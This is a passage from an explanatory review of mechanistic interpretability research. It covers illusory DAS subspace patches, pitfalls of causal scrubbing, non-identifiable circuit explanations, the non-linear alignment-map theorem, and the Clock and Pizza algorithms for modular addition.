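A drop of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a larger drop means it prefers the wrong one. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The effect of the residual-stream direction did not depend mainly on a disconnected part. That direction was also close to the one that most shifts the Name Movers' attention (cosine similarity 0.78), and only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote to it differently depending on the order of the names.

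Makelov and colleagues also tested a null model, a copy of the MLP layer with random weights. They ran DAS on the copy's activations, patched the direction it found, and added the resulting change in the copy's output to the real layer's output. This had an even stronger effect than patching the direction found in the trained layer, which is good evidence that the original result depended on the layer's position rather than on anything it had learned. DAS only needs activations from which the name order can be read and an output matrix that can write to the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

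Using more directions didn't solve the problem. A patch along 100 directions in the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. When the researchers patched the connected and disconnected parts as separate directions, so that a difference in one could no longer change the other, the drop was only 17%. Separating the parts in the same way in the residual stream left the effect about as large as before (190% and 200%).

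### Changing a fact where it may not be stored

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, covering eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt. The directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the entire layer.

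This also matters for fact editing. The editing method ROME changes an MLP layer's output matrix *W* to *W* + *ab*ᵀ. For an activation *u*, the edit adds (*b*·*u*) × *a* to the layer's output. A patch along *v* adds (*v*·*u*′ − *v*·*u*) × *Wv*. Both multiply a fixed vector by a single number computed from the activation, so any such patch has a corresponding edit with the same effect at the patched token.

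Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, approximating ROME edits by changing activations along one direction. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions were very similar. Without the disconnected part, however, the approximation achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore work through a pathway that the layer doesn't normally use. That would explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME works even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

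### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, first object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the splitting test rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the true direction is (0, 0, 1). Its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0, and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, patching with the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so the test classifies the correct explanation as an illusion.

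The 20% depends on a choice of scale. Wu and colleagues leave the connected part at its original length, which is less than 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code stretches it to length 1. The reply's footnote says that stretching would make the loss even larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The patched state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5, and the true direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points the same way. Without stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the true one. The splitting test therefore can't identify the illusion in the toy network on either scale. It can distinguish more in GPT-2 small, where connected parts can point in many different directions.

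Wu and colleagues' broader point holds despite the problem with the footnote. Nothing prevents ordinary inputs from producing activations with components in the disconnected dimensions, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too.

Their other objections concern training and evaluation:

- **Accuracy:** The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. On the usual score, then, DAS would not have misled anyone here.
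- **The logit measure:** A large percentage drop can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved but the answer is the same.
- **Factual recall:** Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only have learned to output one particular answer.

The objection about factual recall is convincing and considerably weakens that experiment, but it doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and a new template for testing. The example with 0.505 is also very different from the IOI case. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on these sentences was about 3.3, so a 46.7% drop cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since several heads normally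 contribute to the task.

### Where the two sides agree

When Wu and colleagues ran their own search on the IOI task, they reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore conclude that the residual stream carries the name order and that the MLP contributes little. Both also expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common and accept that DAS can find faithful directions.

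Wu et al. and Makelov et al. disagree about what such a direction means. The MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, and the patch might change only one of them. Wu et al. would regard a well-supported case of such cancellation as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov et al. consider cancellation possible but unlikely, because the effect also appears with random weights and because the signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer.

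The toy network can't settle whether the direction is illusory because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the network's coordinates makes that direction the main path and turns the others into a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They reply that real networks have meaningful boundaries, since attention heads and MLP layers perform different kinds of computation, and that a similar rotation would have to mix activations across those boundaries.

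This dispute matters less for a mechanistic claim about ordinary sentences than the word "illusion" suggests. Whether the signals cancel or the pathway is dormant, layer 8's MLP as a whole doesn't give the Name Movers information about which name to avoid. A researcher who guessed that it did and then found the DAS direction would have a causal experiment supporting a false claim.

### A procedure for checking a direction

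No later paper offers a complete protocol, but the recommendations from 2025 and 2026 fit together with the earlier ones:

1. Train the direction on many pairs of inputs and test it on pairs with new content and wording. Where possible, search in the residual stream.
2. Patch the whole state at the same place, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend. If that has no effect, don't treat the direction's effect as evidence that the network uses the place. If the direction has the larger effect, don't count the excess as stronger evidence.
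3. Repeat the patch with all later attention weights frozen, to see whether it works by redirecting attention.
4. Measure how far the patched activations are from natural ones, and try the patch in other contexts. This is the advice of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*.
5. Find the part of the direction that separates the inputs and the part that moves the output. Remove both at once and check whether the network can still do the task, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, do.
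6. Check which components write to the direction on ordinary inputs, and which ones read from it.

Researchers can also choose directions without looking at patching results. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) looks for parts of the activations that vary as independently of each other as possible, and uses patching only afterwards.

### What each check can miss

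Patching the whole state is a useful reference because it involves no training. DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows, so the effect it finds can exceed that reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, processing a film review. They measure effects as a share of the change from replacing the entire input. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86, compared with 0.10 for the whole state. Freezing attention removed 89% of the direction's effect. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared at the final state before the output.

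A whole-state patch can also look weak because the output depends on two places at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measure the patch both alone and combined with a patch to another part of the sentence, and use the larger effect.

This comparison detects the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 small (46.7% for the direction against −8% for the whole state), but not with the one in the toy network, where patching the whole state also gives exactly *x*′. A larger effect from patching the direction doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, either. Patching the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and the other evidence for that direction is good.

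Measuring distance from natural activations exposes the toy patch, because the network never produces a state like (3, 2, 1) by itself. But Grant and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the reply, found that DAS, sparse autoencoders and simple averages all push activations away from their natural range, so a test based on distance alone would flag too many interventions. They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect behaviour and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, and they stress that the distinction depends on the claim being made.

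Their proposed test projects the patched activation onto nearby natural activations for the intended answer, then adds the remainder to other activations to see whether the output changes. In the toy network, the natural state for an input of 5 is (5, 0, 5), and subtracting it from the patched state (3, 2, 1) leaves (−2, 2, −4). Adding this remainder changes the output by 2 × 2 − 4 = 0, so the test would classify the patch as harmless. That result is reasonable if the claim is only about the output, but it is wrong if the claim is about which coordinate carries the input.

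*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses a simpler rule. It flags activations more than about two standard deviations from normal, and labels them "pernicious" if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. The rule could also flag a genuine mechanism, because a correct patch should have a large effect.

Sutter and colleagues describe "parasite features", which are harder to detect by distance. These features combine a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated one that the network does use. In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues learned an intervention that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so there is no reason to expect a competent model to follow one. This result answers the objection about low accuracy better than the original MLP result does, because the interventions had strong effects.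 However, the search was slightly more flexible than standard DAS, and standard DAS was much less consistent on the same tasks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that non-linear searches are even more permissive.

Sutter and colleagues' other case was the plausible hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether to carry a one when it adds. The learned intervention could change the tens digit as predicted, for example changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The search for this intervention was confined to a plane, so they moved activations to points across that plane and recorded the model's answers. Activations from different inputs varied along one diagonal, but the answers changed when activations were moved along the other. For a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement, the inputs' activations already lay in the region that produced the matching output.

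Removing the whole plane lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components might have compensated, but the result gives little reason to think the model needs this feature to add.

Removing only the mixed direction can make the network appear to depend on it, so it is important to remove the whole plane. In the toy network, removing (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (*x*, 0, *x*) into (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*) and changes the output from *x* to 0. Removing the first two coordinates together leaves the output at *x*.

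Researchers can also test the checks themselves. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives real models extra pathways that have no effect when the models process the benchmark's ordinary prompts. Since the researchers know which interventions activate the added pathways, they can score each detection method against the correct answer.

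## Incompatible algorithms that fit the same network

An algorithm can pass every test that researchers run on a network even though the network runs a different algorithm. This problem, called non-identifiability, can arise even in a program that only compares two numbers, when researchers test explanations of it with causal scrubbing.

### How causal scrubbing works

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The test makes every replacement that should be harmless if an explanation is true, then checks whether the network still performs as well.

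Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives an example of a network that takes three numbers as input. Under the example hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of those two numbers is greater than 3. The third number and a further part, C, don't matter. A should reach the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, so its activation on the second input should be able to replace its activation on the first. C can take its activation from any input.

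The full test makes such replacements throughout the network:

1. Choose a reference input at random.
2. For each part that has a role in the hypothesis, choose a random input on which that role has the same result as on the reference input, and use the activation from there. Work backwards from the output, so that the replacements build on one another.
3. For each part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, use its activation on a random input.
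4. Repeat many times, and compare the average loss (a measure of the network's errors) with the ordinary loss.

In causal scrubbing, a clear rise in the loss counts against the hypothesis. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on small hand-built programs whose algorithms they knew. One program added four digits in the order ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, and they tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The hypothesis that only swapped the first two digits had the same intermediate sums as the program, and its loss stayed at about 0. The other hypotheses raised the loss, and the increase was larger when more of their intermediate sums were wrong. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject many wrong accounts of a computation even when they give the right final answer.

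### Two explanations with a perfect score

Another of their programs takes two numbers from 1 to 9, x₀ and x₁, and outputs whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis is that it outputs whether x₀ > x₁. The two conditions always agree for positive numbers. For instance, (5, 2) satisfies both 1/5 < 1/2 and 5 > 2. But the program first computes two reciprocals, which the hypothesis leaves out.

The hypothesis treats the whole comparison as a single step. On (5, 2) the result is "true", so causal scrubbing may substitute any other pair with that result, such as (9, 4). The program then computes 1/9 < 1/4, which is true. These substitutions never change the output, so the hypothesis gets a loss of 0, the same as the correct explanation. Random labels gave a loss of 0.49.

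Scheurer and colleagues point out that the hypothesis correctly describes how the network maps inputs to outputs. They found it easy to mistake the hypothesis for an account of the steps in between when a function has an "obvious" algorithm. A prior-driven guess usually supplies that algorithm.

One reader of the post replied that a more detailed hypothesis gets a stricter test. For example, a hypothesis that spelled out the steps of quicksort would fail on a network that used merge sort, a different sorting algorithm. But more detail doesn't expose the reciprocals. Suppose the hypothesis also states that one part stores x₀ and another stores x₁, when they really store 1/x₀ and 1/x₁. The test replaces the first part's activation with its activation on another input that has the same x₀. That input also has the same 1/x₀, so nothing changes. Causal scrubbing checks which inputs a part treats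 as equivalent, but not what value it holds for them. Redwood Research acknowledged when it introduced the method that this is "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses".

The explanations using x₀ and 1/x₀ make different predictions once negative numbers are allowed, even though each quantity determines the other. For (2, −1), x₀ > x₁ is true but 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ is false.

Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that gets the program's answers wrong. In an example from Scheurer and colleagues, the program adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is randomly 1 or −1, and the hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Replacing that number at random removes the error in a quarter of cases, doubles it to 4 in another quarter, and leaves it at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes.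 Looking at the loss on individual inputs would reveal the problem.

In the comments, one of the method's developers regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and thought it better to treat it as a way to derive a strong prediction from a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can yield a true prediction, so a pass is evidence for the hypothesis but not proof.

### Axioms for the steps in between

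Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that causal scrubbing and interchange-intervention accuracy mainly compare outputs, so they don't directly check the intermediate steps. The researchers propose four conditions they call axioms.

The researcher divides the network and the explanation into the same number of successive steps. At each point, a translation α turns the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, and a translation γ turns symbols back into activations. For every step *i*, the two results in each row below must agree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, where ε is the error the researcher tolerates.

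| Axiom | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network through step *i*, then apply α | Run the explanation through step *i* |
| Component equivalence | Run the network through step *i*, then apply α | Run the network up to step *i*, apply α, then run step *i* of the explanation |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's usual output | Run the explanation through step *i*, apply γ, then let the network finish |
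| Component replaceability | The network's usual output | Run the network up to step *i*, apply α, run step *i* of the explanation, apply γ, then let the network finish |

The two prefix axioms exist because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20%. Checking an axiom only requires counting the disagreements on a set of test inputs.

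A researcher who applies the axioms to the program with the reciprocals must be more explicit. If the first step ends once the program has computed the reciprocals, the explanation must also have a first step that produces a result. On the input (5, 2), the activations at that point are 0.2 and 0.5. An explanation in which the program stores the original numbers predicts 5 and 2, so it fails if α reads the activations without transforming them.

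However, the researcher chooses α. If α(*a*) = 1/*a*, the activations translate to 5 and 2, and if γ(*a*) = 1/*a* as well, the explanation satisfies all four axioms. The axioms therefore exclude the rival explanation only if something restricts the translations. Their advantage over causal scrubbing here is that a reader can see the reciprocal in α. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as a minimal set, necessary but perhaps not always sufficient.

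They also applied the axioms to a small transformer that predicts whether a list of ten logical conditions on up to five variables can all be true at once. In their explanation, the first part of the network parses each condition, and the second tests different combinations of true and false values for the variables. Five variables allow only 32 combinations, so a small network could feasibly test them. They report that the explanation satisfies the axioms.

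### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a large network, nobody can list all the explanations that would pass a test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for an extensive search. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

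They searched in both of the orders that interpretability researchers use:

- **Circuit first.** List every part of the network that could be a circuit, and keep the ones that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Then go through each circuit layer by layer and find every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits each neuron's activations.
- **Algorithm first.** Write down a formula for XOR, then search for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Keep the mappings whose interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%.

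The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas in this example. Both fitted the network perfectly, for a total of 159 different mappings. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

A second network of the same size shows how one circuit can have many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 for one of its circuits. The activation of one neuron in the first layer is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one input is, and lowest when both are. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher must choose a threshold. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is about 0 and "neither" if it is 0.32. Another neuron in the same layer can also be read in both ways. In half of the 24 interpretations, the first neuron computes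 "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half they switch roles.

Other interpretations differ much less. Suppose *p* is "not both" and *q* is "neither". In two of the interpretations, the next layer computes *r* = "*p* implies *q*" and *s* = "*p* or *q*". One of them takes the output to be "not *r*", and the other takes it to be "*s* and not *r*":

| Inputs | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* | not *r* | *s* and not *r* |
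|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas disagree only when *r* and *s* are both 0, which no input produces. Counting such formulas separately quickly produces a large total, so the figure of 45,543 overstates how many substantially different explanations fit the network.

The algorithm-first search was also more selective than its 159 mappings suggest. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity, and only four fitted. Requiring a perfect score therefore ruled out most of the algorithms but still left more than one.

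### What changes with size and training

Larger networks might need only a small part of themselves for such a simple task, which would leave fewer candidates. Méloux and colleagues found the opposite when they trained networks of several sizes on different logic gates. These are the median numbers of explanations among networks with at least one:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
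|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first counts are too low because the researchers skipped circuits that contained more than about two-thirds of the network.

When a network was trained to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change up to six. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. It had no significant effect on the algorithm-first search. Méloux and colleagues conclude that training can remove some explanations but is unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

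They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

It is an open question whether language models have the same problem. XOR has only four inputs (apart from added noise), so a test has few chances to tell two explanations apart. A study of a language model can use thousands of sentences, but the model also has far more parts in which to find a match. The number of explanations fell with more tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but it rose with network size.

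### A theorem about flexible maps

The trouble that the translation α caused in the reciprocals example is general. Before swapping an internal value, researchers usually convert a layer's activations to new coordinates with a reversible function called an *alignment map*. They then swap one or more of the new coordinates and convert the result back. DAS uses only rotations, which are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, also allows nonlinear maps.

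In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, four of the researchers who later described parasite features prove what happens without the limit. If an algorithm and a network both solve a task, some alignment map makes them agree on every swap, so interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%. The theorem covers swaps of values that come from real inputs, and it rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs could be numbered in a list, as texts can.
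- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network answers correctly on every input.

The IOI task shows why the theorem holds. One algorithm for the task stores a single value, the order of the names. The answer is the second name if the order is ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to") and the first name if it is ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to").

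1. Different sentences produce different activations, so the activations identify the sentence. The map can therefore put the order of the names in one coordinate and keep enough in the others to identify the sentence.
2. A researcher now replaces the order with its value from another sentence. If the value is the same as before, nothing needs to change, because the network already answers correctly.
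3. If the value is different, the coordinates describe a combination that no real sentence produces, such as an ABAB sentence marked ABBA. Since the map never meets this combination in normal use, it is free to convert it back into any unused activation. It picks one that makes the network output the other name.
4. If the algorithm has more variables, the same construction works layer by layer.

The network only needs to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, while the map computes which answer the algorithm would give. The second assumption is also quite realistic. The four researchers prove that a transformer with random initial weights and unlimited numerical precision almost certainly satisfies it.

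### Perfect alignment without the ability

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, so the researchers checked whether training can find one. In their first task, hierarchical equality, the network receives four short vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A trained three-layer network does this almost perfectly.

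With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the first layers much better than the third, so a researcher might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and then combines them. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the fit no longer indicated where the network computes them. The most complex map even reached over 80% accuracy, in the best of five runs on a yes-or-no task, on a network with random weights that can't do the task.

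Not every algorithm could be matched in practice. One that just stores a copy of the first vector stayed at around 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small for it, since the vector seems to be present in the network's activations.

For the IOI task, the researchers tried to match an algorithm that stores the order of the names to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched the middle layer of models of every size, with 100% accuracy when the weights were random. Accuracy was lower for the two smallest models after training, perhaps because training had made their activations less varied and the necessary information harder to extract.

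These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also give a null model for any study that uses flexible maps, and because that null model scores 100%, no trained network can beat it.

However, when the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A map that had found the network's own representation of name order should not depend on which names appear. The perfect scores came from tests on new sentences with familiar names, so a test with new names would have exposed the problem.

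### What a simpler map can show

Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof and distinguishes some of the rival explanations. For example, no linear function turns the reciprocals of the numbers from 1 to 9 back into the numbers themselves, so requiring α to be linear would have excluded the false explanation of the comparison program.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a similar pair of algorithms for a four-bit version of hierarchical equality. Geiger and Icard are among the main developers of causal abstraction. The first algorithm stores whether the first two bits are equal and whether the last two are equal, then compares the results. The second stores whether the first two bits are equal and also the final answer, then copies the answer to the output. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, the first algorithm stores (0, 0) and the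 second stores (0, 1).

A reversible function turns one pair of stored values into the other by keeping the first value and replacing the second with 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they aren't. With that function as the map, a system that runs one algorithm also counts as running the other. But the function isn't linear, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps could tell the algorithms apart if the system stored nothing else.

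The experiments on Pythia-410M suggest that the complexity of the map is informative too. The model begins to do the IOI task after about 3,000 training steps, and the maps needed for a good match become simpler as training goes on:

| Alignment map | When the match is close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Almost throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
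| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Later in training |
| Linear | Only in the fully trained model |

The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task, as expected if training gradually produces the name-order variable in a form that is easy to read and change. The 8-layer map's result gives no evidence that training does this, because it is the same before and after the model learns the task.

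Even so, the four researchers say they can't formally justify the preference for linear maps. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too. Networks also seem to store some information non-linearly, such as days of the week, which can lie on a circle. A linear map might miss such a variable, while a map flexible enough to find it might also find variables that aren't there. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who train probes have argued for years about the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, without agreeing on a rule.

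The general theorem no longer applies when the maps are restricted to linear ones, but some false explanations still pass. Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features with linear maps.

### The reply from the developers of causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues connect the problem to an old debate in philosophy. An early proposal was that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states in the right order. Critics answered that far too many systems would qualify if any mapping were allowed. Causal abstraction adds the requirement that the system respond correctly to interventions. The alignment theorem shows that this isn't enough if the mapping is still unrestricted.

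Geiger and colleagues agree that the choice of mappings needs attention, and warn that lax constraints could admit "an excess of representational claims". They argue that researchers will make the most progress on such questions by looking at generalisation and prediction. The failure on new names fits this view. The four researchers who proved the theorem describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. Both sides accept that a match under swaps is not sufficient by itself, and both give generalisation an important role.

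Later work still leaves researchers free to choose the mapping between a network and an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that if an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, it remains one after any reversible change of the network's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that the mapping isn't unique. It compares networks using simplified representations from which linear maps of limited size must be able to identify the output.

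### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that does this well may be good enough. They see the defense of DAS written in reply to Makelov and colleagues as partly this kind of argument. They also draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the same motion with different quantities and physicists don't expect an experiment to show which is right.

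The comparison with physics holds for only some of the rival explanations. The two versions of mechanics give the same prediction for every experiment, whereas x₀ > x₁ and 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ disagree about (2, −1). Explanations that agree on the tested inputs may imply very different behavior on other inputs, and people often want an explanation of an AI system because they can't test every situation in advance. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

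A researcher who wants to change a model's answers on familiar sentences can use any map that works on them. A mechanistic claim needs more evidence, because a test can't establish that the first neuron computes "not both" if the claim that it computes "neither" would also pass. Someone who guesses the familiar algorithm and tests only that one may get a perfect score without learning that a rival algorithm would have scored the same.

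Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, it never narrowed the candidates to one, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing each explanation in several independent ways.

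The most useful additional test is one for which the competing interpretations predict different outputs. For the comparison program, that means testing negative numbers. For the two XOR interpretations with different final gates, a researcher could set the neurons for *r* and *s* to activations that count as 0 and check the output, which should be 1 under one interpretation and 0 under the other. That state never occurs naturally, though, so the result might not show which gate the network uses on real inputs.

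## Revised explanations of modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers have also had to correct explanations of small networks that they thought they fully understood. The best known of these networks learn modular addition, in which numbers return to 0 at a fixed value *p*, like hours on a clock. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues published a step-by-step account of a small transformer that adds modulo 113, and supported it with ablations (tests that remove part of a network). Later studies mostly accept the first step of that account but disagree about the second. Explanations of how networks perform a related task, group multiplication, have changed twice.

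### The Clock algorithm

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network places each number on a circle and adds angles. On a clock with *p* = 12, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

The network stores points rather than angles, with the cosine as one coordinate and the sine as the other. To add two angles, it has to multiply coordinates:

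cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* × cos *y* − sin *x* × sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* × cos *y* + cos *x* × sin *y*

For 10 and 3, this gives

cos 390° = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin 390° = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

which is the point at 30°. The network then compares this point with the position of every possible answer *c*. If *w* is the angle of one step,

logit of *c* = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

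The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87, which is too close, so real networks use several circles with different step sizes. On a second circle with steps of 150°, the neighbours score −0.87, so their total over both circles is 0, while the right answer's is 2.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and asked what happens when a network can't easily multiply. Attention can multiply in a transformer, so they trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with all attention weights fixed at the same value. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but the network with fixed attention didn't behave like a Clock.

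In their explanation, the network averages the two points. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15° and 0.26 from the centre. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the average is at 195° and 0.97 from the centre. The two averages lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its average on that line, and each other answer has its own line. The lines cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network has to determine which slice the average is in.

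That step needs absolute values instead of multiplication. The MLP layer can compute these easily, because its neurons use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and two such neurons together give an absolute value. The resulting logit is approximately

logit of *c* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor is the average's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's logit. The right answer therefore gets 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, the average is the centre, which gives no information about the answer. With *p* = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many nearly are. Using several circles again solves the problem, since numbers that are almost opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The fixed-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% when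 Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% with three.

### Telling them apart

The extra factor gives a way to separate the two algorithms, because it makes the Pizza's confidence depend on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues call their measure distance irrelevance:

average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same *a* − *b* / spread of the correct logit over all pairs

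The score is 0 if the difference between the inputs completely determines the correct logit, and close to 1 if it has no influence. Pizza networks typically score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. In the Pizza, only the average of the embeddings matters, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The two networks scored 99% and 33%.

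Zhong and colleagues also tested how well each of the two logit formulas fit the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Anyone who had read about the Clock and tested only that formula could have taken 75% as confirmation, although the score mostly reflects what the two formulas have in common.

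### What decides the algorithm

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers with an adjustable mixture of the two kinds of attention:

attention used = α × ordinary attention + (1 − α) × fixed attention

The networks mostly scored as Pizzas at low α and as Clocks at high α, with a fairly sharp change between them. The change came at a higher α in wider networks. The researchers suggest that widening a network adds more capacity to its linear layers than to its attention, so it takes more attention to produce a Clock. Some networks may use both algorithms, one on some circles and the other on the rest.

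Zhong and colleagues report that changing the initial weights can also change the algorithm. Their main experiments used a new α for every network, so they don't show how often the training seed alone determines the algorithm.

Many networks fit neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share among deeper ones was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

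### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

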